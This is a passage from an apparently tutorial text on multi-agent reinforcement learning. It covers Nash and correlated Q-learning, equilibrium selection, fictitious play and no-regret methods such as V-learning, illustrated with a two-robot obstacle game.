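Differences between tables fade when robots learn together from the same experience, but the proof relies on the tables' entries being separate, so it does not cover networks. Designers can avoid the problem by training one network and sending the finished weights to every agent, or by having the agents average their weights regularly, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues' networked agents do with their critics. Identical copies can still disagree if two actions have almost equal values and the agents' chips round them differently. Rounding the values to coarser steps with a shared random offset, as Parada and colleagues do for their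 grids, makes such disagreements rare.

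## Does the method work for agents with different goals?

In a team, the best joint action is the same for everyone. When each agent has its own reward, the best joint action for one agent may be poor for another, so the agents need a different standard for choosing a joint action. Most algorithms for this case use an equilibrium.

Suppose the two robots now belong to different firms and meet at an obstacle they can pass on the left or the right. Both earn more if they pass on the same side, but robot 1's route continues to the left and robot 2's to the right. Each cell gives robot 1's reward first.

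| | Robot 2 left | Robot 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 left** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot 1 right** | 0, 0 | 6, 10 |

The equilibria in earlier sections are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Here "both left" and "both right" are Nash equilibria because a robot that switches sides alone gets 0. In a third, robot 1 goes left with probability 5/8 and robot 2 with probability 3/8, and each earns 3.75 on average. Ozdaglar and colleagues cite the theorem that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise.

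In a correlated equilibrium, the agents' choices can depend on a shared source of randomness. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. If the mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between "both left" and "both right", each robot earns 8 on average. A robot that hears "left" knows that the other robot heard "left" too, so going right would earn it nothing.

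It makes sense for an agent to play its part of an equilibrium only if the others play theirs. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a game in which students each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In experiments, people's choices average around 30, so the winning number is about 20, and a student who works out the equilibrium and picks 0 loses.

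### A table for every agent

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) extends Q-learning to agents with different rewards. An agent cannot compute an equilibrium from its own table alone, because the equilibrium also depends on the other agents' rewards. In *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (Hu, 1998), an earlier summary of the work, each of two agents keeps one table for its own Q-values and another for its opponent's. With $n$ agents, each keeps $n$ tables and repeats the following steps.

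1. It observes the state, the joint action, every agent's reward and the next state $s'$.
2. It reads the entries for $s'$ in all $n$ tables as the payoffs of a game played once, called the stage game.
3. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Let $N_j(s')$ be agent $j$'s expected payoff in it.
4. It updates every agent's table, including its own:

$$Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) + \alpha\big[\,r_j + \gamma N_j(s')\,\big]$$

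5. It plays its own part of an equilibrium computed from the tables for the new state, apart from occasional exploration.

The only change from the team update is that an equilibrium payoff replaces the maximum. If all agents receive the same rewards, their $n$ tables are also the same, and agents that always select the equilibrium with the highest payoff are doing ordinary Q-learning on joint actions.

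For ten agents with three actions each, the joint table has 59,049 entries per state, and the extra tables bring the total to 590,490.

### What keeps the copies equal

Agent 1's copy of agent 2's table is useful only if it matches the table agent 2 uses. The induction from the team case still applies when each agent's memory is the full set of $n$ tables, but its conditions are harder to meet.

Agents with different goals need to see one another's rewards. For example, robot 1 learns nothing about robot 2's preference from receiving 10 at this obstacle. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. One player's gain is the other's loss, so each player can work out the other's reward from its own.

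Agents with different goals also need to see one another's actions. Team members whose values stay identical can calculate these actions, because their choice rule is deterministic. But in some games the only equilibrium is mixed, so each agent draws its action at random. Its opponents know the probabilities but not the action drawn.

An agent cannot work out the other agents' starting values or learning rates from its observations, so it has to assume them. A natural choice is zeros in every table and a learning rate of $1/k$ at the $k$-th visit to an entry, because any agent that sees the joint actions can count the visits.

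The robots can lose reward if one guesses the other's starting values wrong. Suppose both use a learning rate of 0.5 and see all actions and rewards. Each finds the first equilibrium on a shared list of joint actions, ordered "left, left", "left, right", "right, left", "right, right". Robot 1 keeps a table for each robot and fills both with zeros. Robot 2 also fills its table for robot 1 with zeros, but it starts the table for itself at 20 to encourage exploration. Robot 1 does not know this.

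| Attempt | Equilibrium robot 1 computes | Equilibrium robot 2 computes | They play | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | left, left | left, left | 10, 6 |
| 2 | left, left | left, right | left, right | 0, 0 |
| 3 | left, left | left, left | left, left | 10, 6 |
| 4 | left, left | left, right | left, right | 0, 0 |
| 5 | left, left | left, left | left, left | 10, 6 |

After the first attempt, robot 2's own entry for "left, left" falls from 20 to 13, while its entry for "left, right" stays at 20. Robot 2 therefore no longer calculates "left, left" to be an equilibrium. Robot 1's copy of the same table has 3 for "left, left" and 0 everywhere else, so robot 1 expects its partner to go left. From the fifth attempt on, both robots always go left.

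The robots never play the two joint actions in which robot 1 goes right, so robot 2's own entries for those actions stay at 20 and the robots' copies never become equal. Hu calls this kind of resting point a conjectural equilibrium, in which each agent's beliefs fit the outcomes it sees and its strategy is the best reply to those beliefs.

### When a small error changes the equilibrium

In a team, differences in starting values can fade because nearly equal tables have nearly equal maxima. When agents have different goals, nearly equal tables can have very different equilibrium payoffs. Suppose the robots choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and "both left" and "both right" each total 16 in the true game. If errors of 0.01 raise the first total in robot 1's tables and the second in robot 2's, robot 1 computes payoffs of 10 and 6 for the obstacle state, while robot 2 computes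 6 and 10, so the small errors make their estimates of each payoff differ by 4.

The choice of equilibrium also affects earlier states. Suppose each robot earns 1 on the step before they reach the obstacle, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The new sample for that step is 10 for robot 1 and 6.4 for robot 2 if the update uses "both left", and the reverse if it uses "both right". *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) points out that each equilibrium leads to its own set of Q-values. That paper computes equilibria with the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a method for two-player games that finds one equilibrium at a time. The one it finds can depend on where the search starts, so agents need to run the same program with the same settings.

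Most convergence proofs avoid the problem by restricting the game. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Nash Q-learning converges if the learning rates decay in the usual way, the agents keep trying everything, and every stage game they meet during learning satisfies one of two conditions:

- Some joint action gives every agent its highest payoff.
- The game has a saddle point, which is a Nash equilibrium where an agent never loses if another agent departs from it.

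Under either condition, the agents must also use the matching equilibrium consistently in their updates. Every team game meets the first condition. The obstacle game with different preferences fails it because the robots' highest payoffs come from different joint actions. The game also fails the second condition because, at each of the three equilibria, some departure by one robot lowers the other's payoff.

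Hu and Wellman's experiments suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. In both of the two-player grid games they tested, the stage games violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the first game, which has one equilibrium Q-function (a set of Q-values consistent with equilibrium play). It sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. This fits the obstacle calculation, where the sample for the earlier step depends on which equilibrium the agent selects.

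In these grids, agents using Nash Q-learning were also more likely to reach a joint optimal path than agents using single-agent Q-learning. Both players did better even when only one of them used Nash Q-learning. This is encouraging for practice, because a Nash Q-learner facing an ordinary Q-learner keeps a table for its opponent that the opponent does not use. A version that balanced exploration with exploitation during play improved performance further.

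A newer theorem, in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), restricts the rule for selecting an equilibrium. It covers Nash Q-learning in tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the estimates settle at the last step first and then at each earlier one. The rule must ensure that as errors in the stage-game payoffs shrink to zero, errors in the selected equilibrium's values do too. Under this condition, the agents' Q-values converge, and the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy falls to zero.

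The paper's experiments rank equilibria by total payoff. That rule fails the requirement at the obstacle, because even a tiny error can determine which of two equilibria with equal totals ranks higher. Choosing the first equilibrium on a shared list works there, because "both left" remains an equilibrium when the entries are slightly wrong.

Ranking by total payoff has another drawback in that paper's setting, where each agent must reach its objective with at least a required probability. If two agents each require 0.6, an equilibrium with success rates of 0.95 and 0.5 ranks above one where both rates are 0.7, even though only the second meets both requirements.

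### Correlated Q-learning and four ways to choose

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed correlated Q-learning in 2003. It has the same structure as Nash Q-learning but computes a correlated equilibrium of each stage game. Linear programming does this quickly, whereas finding Nash equilibria is hard in general. But a game usually has infinitely many correlated equilibria. At the obstacle, using a coin of any bias to choose between "both left" and "both right" gives one. Greenwald and Hall therefore defined four rules for choosing among them.

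| Rule | What the agents maximise | Result at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of all payoffs | Any coin between the two sides, total 16 |
| Egalitarian | The lowest payoff | A fair coin, 8 each |
| Republican | The highest single payoff | "Both left" or "both right", with 10 for one robot |
| Libertarian | Each agent's own payoff | Robot 1 selects "both left", robot 2 "both right" |

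Under the first three rules, every agent solves the same problem, so agents with equal tables find the same answer unless there is a tie. The utilitarian and republican rules end in a tie here, so the robots would need a convention, as in a team. The egalitarian rule has a single answer, but the robots can carry it out only with shared randomness. If each tossed its own coin, they would pass on the same side half the time and earn 4 each instead of 8.

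The libertarian rule produces a mismatch even with equal tables and no ties. Robot 1 goes left, its part of "both left", and robot 2 goes right, its part of "both right". Both receive 0. Each robot has the other's table and could predict this, but under the rule it still plays its part of its favourite equilibrium. The result is not an equilibrium, since either robot would gain by switching sides.

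If each robot also used its favourite equilibrium to value the obstacle state, each would record a value of 10 for itself. These values would add up to 20, although no joint action gives more than 16 in total. The robots would then keep choosing routes that lead to the obstacle, even when a detour would give each of them 5 instead of the 0 they actually get.

### Learning without the others' rewards

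Competitors rarely publish their rewards, so researchers have asked what agents can learn by watching only one another's actions. In fictitious play, the oldest such method, each player forms beliefs about its opponent from the frequencies of past actions, as Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners do, and plays the best reply to those beliefs. Ozdaglar and colleagues list two classes of game in which the players' beliefs always converge to a Nash equilibrium, namely two-player zero-sum games and games in which all players have the same payoff.

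Agents' beliefs can converge without their actions becoming coordinated. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they pass on the same side and 0 otherwise. Robot 1 begins as if it had seen its partner go left once and right 1.5 times, and robot 2 as if it had seen left 1.5 times and right once. So robot 1 goes right and robot 2 goes left. After every attempt, both update their counts and switch sides, so they never earn anything, even though their beliefs approach one half for each side, which is a Nash equilibrium. With identical starting counts, they would pass on the same side from the first attempt.

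In other games, the beliefs themselves never settle. In an example by Lloyd Shapley from 1964, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first earns 1 if the numbers match. The second earns 1 if its number is one higher than the first player's, with 1 following 3. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each number with equal probability, which gives each player 1/3 on average. Under fictitious play, the second player keeps switching to the next number and the first keeps switching to match it. The players stay longer on each number as their records of past play grow, so the frequencies of their choices keep swinging. However, one of them wins every round, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

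Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that the difficulty goes beyond fictitious play. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and what everyone plays, but not the other players' payoffs. Every uncoupled rule that adjusts strategies smoothly based on current play fails to converge to a Nash equilibrium in some games with exactly one such equilibrium.

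Nash Q-learning falls outside this result because its agents use one another's rewards. Rules that rely on memory and random search also fall outside it. Yongacoglu and colleagues' independent learners reach equilibria without seeing anyone else's reward, but they switch policies at random, and the theorem covers only certain games.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

Uncoupled learners can reach weaker kinds of equilibrium. The key quantity is external regret, which is how much more reward an agent would have received by always playing the best single action against the same play by the others. The regret of team learners instead measures the loss relative to the best joint policy.

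If every agent's average external regret falls to zero, the frequencies of the joint actions they have played approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is defined like a correlated equilibrium, except that each agent must decide whether to obey the mediator before hearing its recommendation. Zero regret leads to this equilibrium because both require that no agent would have gained from always playing one action. For example, if the robots have alternated between "both left" and "both right", robot 1 has averaged 8. Against the same moves by robot 2, it would have averaged 5 by always going left and 3 by always going right, so it has no regret, and neither does robot 2.

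V-learning, by Chi Jin and colleagues, applies the idea to episodic tasks with several states. Each agent stores one value per state and runs a no-regret algorithm over its own actions in that state. D'Andrea and Light (2026) note in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the method finds correlated or coarse correlated policies, and that the amount of data it needs does not depend on the number of joint actions.

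The agents do not need a shared random seed while they learn, but they do need one to play the final policy. That policy is a random draw from the agents' past behaviour, and the guarantee applies to combinations they used together. If the robots' past episodes alternate between the two sides and each robot draws an episode separately, they mismatch half the time and earn 4 on average. If they draw the same episode, they earn 8. In tasks with several steps, they must make a new common draw at each step.

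Tasks without a fixed end are harder. The natural target would be a coarse correlated equilibrium in which one rule assigns each state a distribution over joint actions. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2023 that even approximating such an equilibrium is computationally hard in general for two players who take turns. D'Andrea and Light therefore look for a property of the whole sequence of policies the learners go through, whether or not the policies settle.

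A joint policy is drawn from the learners' record, together with a state that it visits. The players see the state but not the policy. Each may follow the policy's recommendation or commit to a fixed action for this one step, after which everyone follows the drawn policy. The record is called a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing.

One example has two players who can each pay 1/2 to invest. In the good state each earns 1, and in the bad state each investment raises the chance of reaching the good state by a third. The discount factor is 0.8. Investing in the bad state is worthwhile only if the other player invests there with probability below 1/2.

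- If the players must settle on fixed policies, only three equilibria are possible. Either one player always invests in the bad state and the other never does, or both invest half the time.
- A record can also split evenly between two policies, in which one player invests with probability 2/3 and the other not at all. A player that committed to investing would gain 1/26 under the policy where it is the investor and lose 1/26 under the other. The two cancel, so it has no reason to commit.

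In the second case each player invests a third of the time on average, which none of the three fixed equilibria allows.

Learners reach this kind of equilibrium if they do two things. At each state they must have vanishing external regret, and they must accurately estimate the values of the joint policy currently in use. D'Andrea and Light prove that the largest gain from committing is at most the sum of the regrets and the average estimation error. They give two algorithms that meet both requirements:

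- In an actor-critic method, each player sees the state, the joint action and its own reward. It does not know the others' rewards, policies or learning rules, and different players may use different rules. Each explores at random with a probability that falls to zero. The proof requires that players who all act at random can get from any state to any other.
- In a policy-gradient method, the players keep their policies fixed during each episode and see only the states, their own actions and their own rewards. With suitable step sizes, this method works in every finite discounted game. The remaining gain falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so eight times as many episodes halve the bound.

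Neither algorithm requires a player to keep copies of the other players' tables. If there are many players and each has only a small influence on the next state, as in traffic routing, the average behaviour is also close to the harder target. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of players.

D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse, that for every equilibrium of their kind, some learners with vanishing regret and accurate estimates reach it. These two requirements alone therefore cannot guarantee a better outcome. With a single state, their equilibrium is the ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium, so each robot at the obstacle is guaranteed an average of at least 3.75, the payoff of the mixed equilibrium, but not the 8 it would get with a shared coin.
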